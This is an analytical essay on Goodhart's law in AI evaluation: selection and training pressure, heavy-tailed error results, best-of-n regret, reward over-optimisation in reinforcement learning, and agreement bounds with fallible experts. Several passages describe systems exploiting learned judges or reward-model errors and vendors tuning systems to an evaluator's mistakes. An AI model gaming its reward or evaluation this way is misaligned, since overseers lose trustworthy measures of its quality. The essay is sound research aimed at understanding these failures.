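# Goodhart's law in evaluations that score AI systems by their match to experts

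## Experts, proxies and the quantity that matters

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. It applies to a common way of evaluating AI systems, in which an evaluator scores a system by how closely its output matches what an expert did or said in the same case. Radiology software scores well by reproducing radiologists' readings, and a driving system by keeping near the path a human driver took. Evaluators usually care about something harder to observe, such as whether patients recover or whether the car arrives without hitting anyone, and they use the match as a proxy because it is easy to compute.

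A hospital tests a system that labels photographs of moles as benign or malignant. On 90 of 100 photographs, the system gives the same label that a dermatologist gave earlier. The hospital wants to know how well the system recognises cancer. This is the target (G), the quantity the evaluation is meant to track. The hospital instead measures the number of matching labels, which is the proxy (M). The dermatologist's labels are the expert reference, meaning the recorded answers, actions or ratings of experts against which an evaluator scores a system. A similarity score is any measure of closeness to such a reference. For labels, the simplest is agreement (a), the share of cases in which the system gives the expert's answer. A translation may be scored by its word overlap with a human translation, and a route by its distance in metres from a driver's path.

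Suppose that biopsies later settle all 100 cases. Labels like these, which come from later events and don't depend on the expert's judgement, are called outcome labels. By these labels, the dermatologist was right on 92 moles and the system on 86. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right by the target whatever the expert said, is therefore 0.92 for the expert (q) and 0.86 for the system (p), while agreement is 0.90. The 90 matches include 84 moles that both got right and 6 on which both made the same mistake. In 2 of the 10 mismatches, the system was right and the dermatologist was wrong. The 6 shared mistakes raise the system's agreement score, while the 2 cases that only the system got right lower it.

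### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made his remark in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the definition of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of this, but the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" with the aim of control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and claimed no deeper analysis behind it. Part of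 the pattern may have arisen even without pressure, because the relationship that looks steadiest among several looks that way partly by chance and may not stay as steady.

The wording most people know came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern followed in a paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997; online 2009), with "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships used for control, whereas Hoskin and Strathern state a rule for every measure. That rule is too strong. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy helps the intended goal from cases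 where it harms it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think arguably came first. Campbell held that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. His law concerns people who know the measure and have something to gain from it, and it covers damage to the thing measured as well as to the measurement. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give an example from English hospitals in the 2000s. Targets for emergency department waiting times led some hospitals to cancel scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and to keep patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances.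 Official figures put 90% of patients within the four-hour limit, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported waits within it. Goodhart also noticed that the people who set a target want to report success, so they may tolerate manipulation when they see it.

The most useful definition of a Goodhart effect for AI evaluation is Manheim and Garrabrant's. They say it occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four variants, only one of which requires another party with aims of its own. In the mole example, high agreement with the dermatologist may well go together with finding cancers among systems that nobody built to imitate the dermatologist. But that relationship isn't guaranteed to hold for systems that someone has chosen or trained for their agreement.

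### Reporting, selecting and training

Optimisation pressure is how strongly people select or train systems, or select single outputs, to raise the proxy. The amount of pressure on a similarity score depends on how people use it.

The mildest use of a proxy is reporting. The hospital computes agreement for a system it already owns and writes 90% in its annual review, and the system does not change as a result. Pressure begins when the hospital compares forty systems and buys the one with the highest agreement. Any property that raises agreement now raises the chance of a sale, even if it has no bearing on cancer, such as a tendency to make this dermatologist's mistakes or luck on these 100 photographs. The more systems the hospital compares, the more likely it is that the top one leads because of such a property. Selection can also take place among a single system's outputs. In best-of-n,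 a developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Training applies even more pressure than choosing among existing systems, because it creates new candidates. A training procedure makes small changes to the system's parameters that improve the score, and repeats this many times, so it can find ways of scoring well that no vendor would have thought of offering. Thomas and Uminsky point out that textbooks describe training a neural network as a search for parameters θ that reduce a cost function J(θ). In deep learning, the measure is therefore the target by definition. When J(θ) is the distance between the system's actions and an expert's recorded actions, the procedure is called behaviour cloning.

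The ranking has exceptions, since keeping the best of a million outputs can exert more pressure than brief training. The uses also overlap in practice. If a team trains its system on dermatologists' labels and then reports the system's agreement with dermatologists, training has already raised that number. New test photographs protect against memorisation, but they do not help if their labels contain the same errors as the training labels. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) identifies a related problem. In its model, the training data are clean, but people who later face the prediction rule alter their own data, at some cost, to get a better prediction. Standard cross-validation, which tests a rule on held-back portions of the training data, does not detect the resulting bias.

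A score can also mislead when nobody is optimising anything. Thomas and Uminsky describe research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked in electronic medical records for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though they made no sense as risk factors. The records showed a stroke only if the person had access to a doctor, chose to go, got the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use health care a lot. The proxy was invalid from the start, without anyone gaming the records. The case also shows that outcome labels can mislead, since these partly reflected who had seen a doctor.

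Goodhart's law adds that optimisation tends to widen any initial gap between a score and the quantity that matters. If a hospital chose among stroke models by their fit to those records, it would risk buying the one that was best at spotting frequent patients. An invalid score needs replacing before anyone uses it, but even a score that was valid last year needs checking again after each round of selection or training, because the evidence for its validity came from systems that had not been through that round.

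### The expert as evidence and the expert as standard

Whether a mismatch with the expert is a fault depends on the expert's role in the evaluation. A radiologist's reading of a scan is evidence about a tumour, and a biopsy can overrule it. A newspaper's chief copy editor, by contrast, sets the target herself, because her rulings define house style. If she rules that the paper spells "per cent" as two words, then that is the paper's style, and no outside test could prove her wrong. Human-like chess is similar, because a developer who wants a program to play like a club player must count a stronger move as a failure if no club player would have found it.

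Asking what could show that an expert was mistaken helps to tell whether the expert serves as evidence or as the standard. The answer depends more on the purpose of the evaluation than on the field. A developer who wants a chess program to win would treat a file of grandmasters' games as evidence about good moves, while a developer who wants a lifelike grandmaster to practise against would treat the same file as the standard.

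Defining the target as an expert's considered view removes any gap between the two, but a score based on similarity to her work can still miss the target in two ways. First, her records can depart from her considered view. A copy editor on deadline may let through a spelling that she would strike out the next morning, and the error becomes part of the expert reference. Second, the score can miss what matters in the records. If it counts words in common with her edited pages, a text can share nearly all its words with them and still break the house-style rule she cares about most.

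Moral and aesthetic judgement don't fit neatly into either role. A developer might score a language model's answers to ethical dilemmas by how close they are to those of a panel of moral philosophers, or its short stories by how close they are to stories that prize juries have admired. Someone who believes in moral facts will regard the philosophers as fallible witnesses to those facts, like the radiologist, while someone who believes that rightness consists in what careful judges approve will see them as closer to the copy editor. No test comparable to a biopsy can decide between these views.

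One could object to the terms "target" and "proxy" themselves. Calling a score a proxy seems to imply that a true value exists apart from it. If ethics and art have no such value, then agreement with good judges is all a system can achieve, and it makes no sense to complain that the system has over-optimised for it.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that the complaint needs weaker assumptions than the objection supposes. In Neth's model, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, a true utility function depends on many features of the world, and the proxy depends on only some of them. The true function may represent moral, aesthetic or some other value. Resources are finite, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits down to the lowest possible level. That outcome is worse than leaving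 things alone if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Making this claim requires only a ranking of states as better or worse, possibly with gaps, and not a unit of goodness or a uniquely correct utility function. The weaker conclusion that maximising the proxy misses the best attainable state requires only that some states are best, not a ranking of the rest.

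Suppose the similarity score for the stories measures vocabulary, sentence length and subject but not whether the plot is coherent. The argument then requires only that incoherent stories, however rich their vocabulary, would be worse than the ones the system writes now. People can accept this whatever they think about the nature of beauty. Neth's result is about where optimisation ends up in the long run. It doesn't specify a rate, and optimising for a proxy could do good for some time before it does harm.

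If this ranking is only the jurors' taste, as the objector may reply, then the target is their judgement of the whole story, and a tally of shared features is still a proxy for it. The objection does hold in the narrow case where the score is a verdict on the output being evaluated, given by the people whose judgement makes that output good or bad. Even then, most people would let a juror change her mind on a second reading, which means accepting that her recorded verdict may not be her best one.

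### Where score and target come apart

In most evaluations of AI systems, the expert serves at least partly as evidence of the quantity that matters, and a system's match to the expert can diverge from that quantity for five main reasons. Every imperfect measure contains error, so picking the highest score out of many favours systems whose scores are too high. Experts make mistakes, and a system that reproduces a mistake scores better than one that avoids it. Many tasks have several good answers but the expert reference holds only one, so a system loses marks for giving a different good answer. In driving and in games, each decision alters the situations that follow, so a system can match the expert on almost every recorded decision and still end up in situations the expert never had to face. Developers also replace the expert with a learned judge, a model fitted to expert ratings or checked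 against them, and a system trained against such a judge can learn to produce outputs that the judge rates highly but the expert would not.

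## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects by what breaks the relationship between the target G and the proxy M. They imagine a decision-maker who cannot observe G, so accepts every option whose M exceeds a threshold. For the hospital buying software to examine moles, the options are the systems on sale, and the threshold is a minimum rate of agreement with the dermatologist.

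Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for M also selects for the difference between M and G. In the simplest model, M equals G plus random noise, so an option with a very high M usually has both a high G and noise that raised its score. When the hospital buys the system that agrees most with the dermatologist, the noise includes that system's luck with the 100 photographs. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it occurs with any inexact measure.

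In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes M to values at which its usual relationship with G no longer holds. People may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. For example, one proxy for translation quality is word overlap with an expert's translation. Among translations that people wrote for readers, more overlap usually goes with higher quality. But a search through all possible strings of words could produce an unordered list of likely words, which overlaps heavily with the expert's text but is useless as a translation.

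Causal Goodhart arises when the decision-maker's action changes how M relates to G, and it can happen even to someone who understands the situation perfectly. The action may set M directly. If the hospital starts showing the dermatologist the system's label before she records her own, she will sometimes defer to it, and agreement will rise although the system is no better at recognising cancer. The action may also hold constant a cause that M and G share. Sharp photographs help both the system and the dermatologist reach the right answer, so clinics with better cameras have higher agreement and higher accuracy. Once every clinic has the same camera, any remaining differences in agreement are a poorer guide to accuracy. Finally, the action may hold constant a step in the causal chain from G to M, which cuts the connection between them.

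In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different goals causes the collapse. A vendor who learns that the hospital chooses systems by their agreement with this dermatologist can tune a system to her habits, including her mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between agents who exploit the choice of measure to serve aims they already had and agents whose motive comes from the decision-maker's incentive. They call cases of the second kind cobra effects, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An adversary usually works through one of the other three variants, for instance by offering systems with unusually large errors in M.

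### The regressional case in numbers

Let M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want to find E[G | M = m], the average G among candidates that score m.

To find it, look for a number b such that the remainder G − bM has zero covariance with M. The covariance of G with M is var(G), because the error is independent of G. The variance of M is var(G) + var(error). The covariance of the remainder with M is therefore var(G) − b(var(G) + var(error)), which is zero when b = var(G)/(var(G) + var(error)). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so knowing M doesn't change the average of the remainder, which stays at zero. It follows that

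E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)).

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. If the error varies as much as the target, the fraction is one half, so a candidate that scores 10 points above average on M is expected to be 5 points above average on G. For any above-average score, the expected G is closer to average than the score is, but it keeps rising as the score rises.

When M and G are each measured in units of their own standard deviation, the slope is the correlation between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and a developer keeps the best of n candidates by M. The gain depends on the top score, which rises slowly as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical bound that the highest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log n), a value the average approaches as n grows. For 100 draws, the bound is 3.03 and the actual average is 2.51.

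| Candidates (n) | Average M of the winner | Average G of the winner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.54 |

The candidate with the highest M out of 100 averages 2.51 on M and 1.5 on G. A developer who could select on G directly would average 2.51 on G from the same candidates. The shortfall widens with every row, but the average of G never falls, so in this model Goodhart's law makes the gain in G smaller than expected but doesn't reverse it. Only 36% (the square of 0.6) of the winner's lead on M comes from the target, and the other 64% is error, so the winner's score greatly overstates its quality, even though picking it was the right decision.

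### Errors with heavy tails

The steady rise in the table depends on the normal distribution, which has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. A normal draw at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. If the density falls as the fourth power of the value, a draw that exceeds some high level has a one-in-eight chance of exceeding double that level, however high the level is.

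El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the model M = G + error and vary the tails of the distributions. They select the top fraction of candidates by M and examine how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as the fraction shrinks towards zero. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. All but one of their theorems assume that the error is independent of G.

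When G and the error are both normal, the correlation within the top group approaches zero extremely slowly. When G is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero at a finite threshold. This is because once an exponential error exceeds some level, its average excess over that level is the same whatever the level is. If the error averages 0.1, keeping the top tenth of candidates raises the average of G from 0.5 to 0.9, and keeping only the top thousandth or the top millionth leaves it at 0.9.

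When G is uniform and the error follows a power law, the correlation between score and G turns negative among the top candidates. The theorem requires the error's density to fall faster than the inverse cube, which keeps its variance finite. The correlation reverses because the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds a given level grows in proportion to that level. A candidate with a low G needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so it overshoots the threshold by more on average. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to candidates with a low G.

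El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave the fourth power out of this theorem for technical reasons, but it gives a simple formula. If the smallest possible error is 0.1, candidates that score at least m on M average m/(2m − 1) on G, when m is at least 1.1. Across all candidates, M and G correlate at 0.96, which most evaluators would consider excellent. The top 5% by M average 0.92 on G, but the top one in 2,700 average 0.67, and the top one in 850,000 average 0.53, hardly better than the 0.50 of a random pick.

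If G follows a power law too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If G has the heavier tail, the correlation between M and G among top candidates approaches 1, and M becomes an excellent guide to G. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, though possibly only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computed examples, the harm appears only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

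*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on an online forum about AI, makes a similar distinction. Its first result applies when the error is independent of the true value and has a tail somewhat heavier than "heavy" strictly requires, and the true value's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. As the threshold on the sum of the true value and the error rises, the expected true value then returns to what it was without selection. Its second result applies when the error's tail is lighter than exponential. The expected true value then rises without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound.

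The post explains the difference by the most likely way to reach a high total. With normal tails, each extra unit of either component reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high total most likely comes from some of both. With heavy tails, each extra unit reduces it by a smaller factor, so a high total most likely comes almost entirely from one component, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

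"Catastrophic" here means only that all the benefit of selection disappears. In a reply to readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, its writers compare this to catastrophic forgetting, where a neural network loses a skill completely but does not become worse than random at it. If the error is independent of G, selection cannot lower the average of G, because for any given size of error, passing the threshold requires G to exceed some level. The post applies the argument to a case where the proxy is expert opinion, in which people generate a huge number of research proposals and keep those that human judges rate highest. It concedes that independence is unrealistic there, because ambitious proposals tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge.

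If the error is not independent of G, the average of G can fall without limit as M rises, even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case by giving the worst candidates the heaviest-tailed errors, so that selecting for extreme values of M finds mostly those candidates. A small average error therefore offers no protection by itself, though the construction does not show how often real proxies have this structure.

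Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two further dependent cases. In one, G and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, and G has the larger variance. At a high threshold m, the average of G is then roughly m(var(G) + c)/(var(G) + var(error) + 2c), which is the regression formula derived above when c = 0. As m rises, the average of G still rises without limit, while the correlation between G and M among the selected candidates goes to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. If the error had the larger variance instead, a strongly negative c could make the average of G fall as m rises, but M and G would then be negatively correlated before any selection, and nobody would have chosen M as a proxy.

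In their other case, G is exponential, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where G is smallest. Selecting on M drives G towards its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the reverse of what the independent cases suggest. They chose this particular form of dependence because the mathematics is tractable, and they leave open what happens when the target is heavy-tailed and dependent on the error.

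They also changed the definitions. Weak Goodhart now means that G stays below its maximum, and strong Goodhart means that G goes to its minimum, so the same behaviour can have a different name in each paper.

| Target and error | G under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, independent | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform, exponential, independent | Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
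| Uniform, power law, independent | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential, heavy-tailed, dependent | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

Similarity scores may also be vulnerable, even though an agreement rate cannot exceed 100% and so has no long upper tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that because the error is M − G, it is large wherever G is extremely low, even if M is unremarkable. For example, a system that agrees with the dermatologist on 99% of moles but misses the deadliest melanomas would score well while doing patients terrible harm. They describe this point as somewhat speculative, because G and the error are then dependent and most of their theorems do not apply.

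El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow to like whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this tendency, and its correlation with the target over randomly drawn settings was 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the target, while the best possible choice among them scored 56,539. They do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy can have a correlation of 0.8 with its target and still select a setting that scores far below the best available.

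### Low average error and high regret

Developers often validate a learned score by its average error against expert ratings. Their loss from relying on the score is called regret, the gap in G between the option they choose and the best one available. Regret can be large even when the average error is small.

Suppose a program grades 1,000 essays out of 100, and the target is the expert's mark. The program matches the expert's mark on 999 essays, the best of which earns 95, and gives 100 to one essay that the expert marked 5. Its average error is less than a tenth of a point, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring essay gets the one worth 5, a regret of 90 points compared with keeping the best essay. Training makes the problem worse, because a writing system trained against this grader could learn to produce only essays like that one, which made up just one in a thousand when the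 developer measured the error.

A guarantee has to be based on the largest error. If M is within δ of G for every available option, the option with the highest M has a G at most 2δ below the highest available. This is because the chosen option's G is at most δ below its M, and its M is at least as high as that of the option with the highest G, which is at most δ below that option's G. In the essay example δ is 95, so the guarantee is useless. If a system can write any text, nobody can check the largest error by sampling typical texts.

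*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes a similar gap for best-of-n with a reward model, which is a score that developers fit to human ratings or preferences. The win rate is the chance that the reward model scores the selected output at least as high as a fresh output from the same system. For best-of-n it is n/(n + 1), because the fresh output has one chance in n + 1 of scoring highest. With n = 100 that is 99%, whether or not the reward model measures anything useful. The regret, however, can grow in proportion to the reward model's error times √n, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound describes how badly selection can go in unfavourable cases, so it is consistent with the table for normal errors, where a larger n always helped.

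One remedy is to distrust unusual outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when measured by win rate, but can still select outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. The paper proposes a version that keeps the selection close to what the original system typically produces, on the reasoning that exploitable errors are more common among rare outputs. With this restriction, performance no longer falls as n grows.

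### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Training moves a system step by step towards a higher M. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the target can improve for a while during training and then get worse. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, and a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here, G is the true reward and M is the reward used in training.

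Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the policy's coordinates in a space with one dimension for every pair of situation and action. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so for any reward function, expected reward increases at a constant rate in one fixed direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random.

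Optimising a proxy is like walking across a field where the proxy increases towards the north and the true reward increases fastest in a direction 60° west of north. Each metre north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. The walker then meets a wall that runs 10° north of east. The only way to increase the proxy further is to follow the wall eastwards, where each metre adds 0.17 to the proxy but subtracts 0.77 from the true reward. If the wall had run 10° north of west instead, both would have kept rising.

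The walls are the faces of the solid. They exist because a policy cannot take an action with a frequency below zero, and doing more of one thing means doing less of another. The true reward can start to fall at a wall only if the angle between the two reward directions is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the field, these angles are 60° and 10°. A proxy that points nearly the same way as the true reward is therefore less likely to cause a fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, on the steepest path, the proxy reward rises no faster on each new stretch than on the previous one. Later walls are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

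To measure the effect, they rescale both rewards so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true reward reached at any level of optimisation pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. If the true reward climbs to 0.80 and ends at 0.55, the drop height is 0.25. A drop height of zero means the true reward ended at its peak for that run, though this peak may be far below 1.

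The experiments used small artificial worlds: square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff the system could slip into, worlds with random transitions between up to 512 states, and worlds shaped like branching trees. In each, the researchers drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other. They trained policies on every proxy at a range of optimisation pressures, which they set by how much randomness the policy had to keep.

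The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues fairly call the effect common but not universal, although their section heading calls it "pervasive". The figure counts drops of any size and depends on the mixture of worlds and proxies they chose. None of the proxies was a similarity score, so the figure doesn't estimate how often training a system to match an expert backfires. The mechanism does carry over to such training, because it requires only limits on what the system can do and a proxy that points in a somewhat different direction from the target.

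### Early stopping and its cost

The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop training. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the proxy's steepness is 1, a step at an angle φ to the proxy increases it by cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward points θ further away, so the step is at an angle φ + θ to it. The true reward then falls if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ.

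With θ = 60°, sin θ is 0.87. The walker goes north, gaining 1 per metre, and stops at the wall because the gain would drop to 0.17, which is below 0.87. Up to that point, no true reward within 60° of the proxy can have fallen. If the gains shrink as training proceeds, as they do on the steepest path, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to their artificial worlds, it prevented every drop. It also gave up some of the true reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random worlds to about 44% in the worlds with a cliff, according to an earlier version of the paper (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Losses varied widely in the random worlds, where the median was only about 0.1%. The rule gives up this reward because it is designed for the worst case. If the wall had bent the other way, the walker would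 have gained 0.94 of the true reward for each metre along it, and the rule would still have required it to stop.

The rule is also harder to apply when systems are scored by their match to experts. It needs an upper limit on the angle θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets this limit too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer who can evaluate the true reward, for example through expert judgement, can use those evaluations to estimate θ directly, though this may be expensive. That works for an automatic reward, but when the proxy is itself closeness to the expert, the developer cannot estimate θ from more expert judgements of the same kind and would need outcome labels or other evidence about the target.

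*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) limits the system's capability instead of its training time. In its model, a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy produces a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any smaller amount of information, there is some proxy that a sufficiently limited agent can maximise to improve on the present state of affairs. This result assumes that some policies chosen without this information are better than others. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't help a developer tell whether a particular proxy is suitable or how limited the agent has to be.

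### Whether most proxies fail mildly

This section may seem to exaggerate the danger. Schools, hospitals and software companies rely on imperfect measures every day, usually with no more than some waste and a few bad choices. Much of the evidence above fits this. In the normal model, selection always helps, and more than 80% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no drop.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's outputs from those of the original model. They prove that when errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured were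 consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ because heavy-tailed distributions are widespread.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues instead that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and training never fully achieves even what they do specify, so the system's behaviour always differs somewhat from the intended goal. The favourable theorems require this difference to meet narrow conditions, which Maier and colleagues think is unlikely. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, they conclude that it should be limited on principle.

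Their premise that some discrepancy always remains is hard to dispute, but their inference that the effect is strong by default is weaker. The theorems describe what follows from each kind of error but not how likely each kind is, and being unsure that an error is harmless is different from having reason to think it harmful. The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is also too broad, because anyone who can bound the angle between proxy and target can use the stopping rule to find a safe point. Their argument is more persuasive as a case for caution when optimisation pressure is high and no such bound is available.

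The objection is strongest for the hospital comparing forty mole systems, none of which was built to imitate its dermatologist. The selection pressure is low, and errors in an agreement rate over 100 photographs are mostly sampling luck, so the winner is probably only somewhat worse than its score suggests. Even so, if agreement and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6, the hospital gets only 60% of the improvement that selecting on accuracy would have given it. The objection is weaker when a system is trained to agree with the dermatologist, because the resulting errors are no longer a matter of independent luck. Karwowski and colleagues note that language models trained against learned reward models have shown the same rise and fall, so mild effects under light selection are poor evidence of what heavier optimisation will do.

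## Agreement with experts who make mistakes

### How closely agreement limits accuracy

A system that agrees with a fallible expert in most cases must be about as accurate as she is, and the agreement rate sets how far their accuracies can differ. Assume that every case has one right answer. When the system and the expert are both right or both wrong, the case affects their accuracies equally. Any difference between p and q therefore comes from cases where only one of them is right. Their answers differ in all of those cases, and they differ in only 1 − a of cases overall, so

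q − (1 − a) ≤ p ≤ q + (1 − a).

Suppose an expert is right in 90% of cases. A perfect system agrees with her only in those cases, so it scores 90% on agreement. A system that agrees with her in 97% of cases has an accuracy between 87% and 93%, yet it scores seven points higher than the perfect system.

A system cannot be perfect if its rate of agreement with the expert, a, is above or below her accuracy, q. Suppose she is right in 90% of cases. If a near-copy matches her in 97% of cases, the two must make the same mistake in at least 7%. If a system matches her in only 80%, she must be right and the system wrong in at least 10%. The system's accuracy, p, therefore cannot exceed 1 − |a − q|.

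| Agreement with the expert (q = 0.90) | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Above 0.90, more agreement lowers the system's best possible accuracy but still raises its worst. This trade-off suits a hospital that only wants software about as good as its dermatologist, but not one that hopes for better software. The hospital also can't easily tell when its scores have passed this point, because it needs outcome labels to estimate q.

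### Independent and shared mistakes

Where a system falls within these limits depends on whether it makes the expert's mistakes or its own. Take a task with two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, and suppose the errors are independent, so that an error by the expert makes an error by the system neither more nor less likely. Both are right in pq of cases and both are wrong in (1 − p)(1 − q). With only two answers, two wrong answers always match, so

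a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For q = 0.90 this simplifies to a = 0.1 + 0.8p. Each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of agreement, so if errors are independent, ranking systems by agreement also ranks them by accuracy. The scores are too low, however, because the expert is imperfect, and even a perfect system gets only 0.90.

Now let s be the share of cases in which both are wrong, whatever the reason. The system alone is wrong in 1 − p − s of cases and the expert alone in 1 − q − s. Subtracting both from 1 gives

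a = p + q − 1 + 2s.

Each extra point of shared mistakes raises agreement by two points and leaves accuracy unchanged. In the mole example, p was 0.86, q was 0.92 and s was 0.06, which gives an agreement of 0.90. With independent errors, s would have been about 0.01 and agreement about 0.80. About ten points of the system's score therefore come from making the dermatologist's mistakes more often than chance would produce.

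When a system shares an expert's mistakes, it can score higher than a more accurate system that doesn't. Suppose the expert's accuracy is q = 0.90. A system with an accuracy of 0.95 whose errors are independent of the expert's will agree with her on 0.86 of the items. A system with an accuracy of 0.88 that makes the same mistake as the expert on 8% of all items will agree with her on 0.94.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that evaluators often cannot assume that a system's errors are independent of errors in the reference, especially when both draw on the same phenomenon or process. For example, a blurred photograph can mislead both a dermatologist and the software, and software trained on her labels may also have learned her habits.

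### What the "human ceiling" limits

Developers often compare a system's agreement with an expert to inter-rater agreement, the rate at which two experts give the same answer. They call this rate a human ceiling because they reason that a system is unlikely to agree with an expert more often than her colleagues do.

A system can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other simply by being right. Two experts who are each right in 90% of cases, with independent errors and two possible answers, agree in 82% of cases. A perfect system agrees with either of them in 90%, because only one expert's mistakes can cause a disagreement.

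A system can score higher than inter-rater agreement, the rate at which experts agree with each other, without being right. Suppose that 70% of dermatologists would call a certain mole benign and 30% malignant. Two dermatologists picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so a system that answers like one more dermatologist from the same pool would also score 58% on average. Software that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random dermatologist 70% of the time, even if the mole is malignant.

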